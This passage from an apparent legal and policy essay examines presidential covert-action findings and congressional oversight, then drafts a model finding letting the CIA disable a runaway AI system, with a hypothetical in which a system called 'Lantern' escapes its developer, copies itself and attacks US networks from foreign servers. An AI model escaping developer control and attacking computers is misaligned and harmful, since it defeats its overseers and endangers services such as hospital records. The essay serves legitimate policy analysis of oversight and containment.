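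They relied on the idea that the president is the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign affairs, a phrase the Supreme Court took in 1936 from a speech John Marshall made in the House in 1800. Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* gives the usual reply, that Marshall was defending a president who was carrying out a treaty, and said in the same speech that Congress could prescribe how to do it. Cinquegrana, a Justice Department lawyer himself, concluded that the endless debate only confirmed that the matter was unclear.

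The Senate Intelligence Committee answered that covert action, unlike receiving ambassadors, is not an exclusive presidential power. Congress pays for it, and it can draw the country into a war that only Congress may declare. The committee wanted "only an effective voice in the process", not a veto. Even the House Republicans, who thought Reagan had substantially complied with the law, said he should not have kept the Iran arms sales from Congress for so long.

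The objection is strongest against rules that might stop the president from acting in time or expose an operation. It is weak against an expiry date for findings, because the president alone would decide whether to renew them. Administration officials told the committee in 1987 that the 48-hour deadline was their only remaining objection to the bill. The bill did not include expiry, so their statement doesn't show that they would have accepted it.

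A statute that forbids delegation raises a closer constitutional question. The administration could argue that a commander in chief may choose which decisions to delegate. Congress could reply that it already requires the president to approve each covert action personally. The president can avoid the question by voluntarily putting the limits in the finding.

### A clause with defined steps

The following text combines several of these limits in a finding that a president could sign before a crisis. It leaves out the formal determinations and the lists of agencies and outside helpers.

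> This finding covers an AI system that is running outside its developer's control and attacking computers in the United States. The CIA must have technical evidence of both facts. Copies and altered versions count as the same system. The CIA may build and test tools to stop such a system and recruit people abroad to help, but it may not place tools in a foreign network before an attack begins. During an attack, the CIA director may approve computer operations to disconnect or stop the system on foreign servers. Officers must be able to reverse the effects and must not expect anyone to be hurt or an essential service to fail. This power ends 72 hours after the first operation. Only the president may approve each of these steps, in a separate memorandum of notification: continuing after 72 hours; destroying data or interrupting an essential service; physically damaging equipment; and any operation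 likely to endanger life. Before each decision, the CIA must report the results so far and explain why milder or open methods would fail. In an emergency, the president may decide orally and sign within 48 hours. Acting against the developer, or against a system that is not attacking, requires a new finding. Within 24 hours of each operation, the CIA must send a written report to the president, the intelligence committees and its inspector general. The report must state the evidence, the effects, and whether a person or software chose the target. The CIA may not use any other finding for these operations. This finding ends after 180 days, or 60 days after a new president takes office, whichever comes first. The president may renew it in writing after receiving a list of every operation.

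Suppose Lantern, the runaway system described earlier, attacks at night from servers in four countries. The director can approve disconnecting all of them within minutes, without waking the president. On the second day a copy appears in a data center that also holds a hospital's records. Disconnecting it would interrupt an essential service, so the president has to decide. If nobody can reach the president, officers can keep working on the other servers. But they must leave the data center alone even if the delay lets Lantern spread, which is the clause's main drawback.

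After 72 hours, the president must sign a memorandum or the operations stop. If officials then want to sabotage the data center, they need another signature and must explain why the company that owns it cannot switch off the power. Disabling a runaway system is the only one of the five AI measures considered earlier that the director could approve under this finding. Spying would continue under its ordinary rules.

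The seventh paragraph matters because older authority may overlap with this finding. Without it, the CIA might disconnect Lantern under this finding and then attack its developer under the 2018 cyber finding, if the 2018 finding is still in force and the developer is in a country it covers.

The clause would not restrain a president who wants to escalate. Reagan approved the stepped-up campaign that included the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, and he would probably have signed any memorandum put in front of him. A president could also replace the finding with a broader one. Congress could make that harder by writing the expiry date and the reserved steps into section 503, but the president might veto the bill.

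It also would not prevent mistakes in the first 72 hours. Officers may disconnect a server before learning that a clinic depends on it. They may think a system has escaped when a foreign government is secretly directing it, and that government could interpret the shutdown as an attack. Officials might also stretch the word "attacking" to cover a system that is only probing American networks, or claim that a heavily altered copy is a new system with its own 72 hours.

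The clause also binds only the CIA. The president could often give the same job to Cyber Command without a finding. Preventing that would take a matching order to the armed forces or a change to the 2018 law on military hacking.
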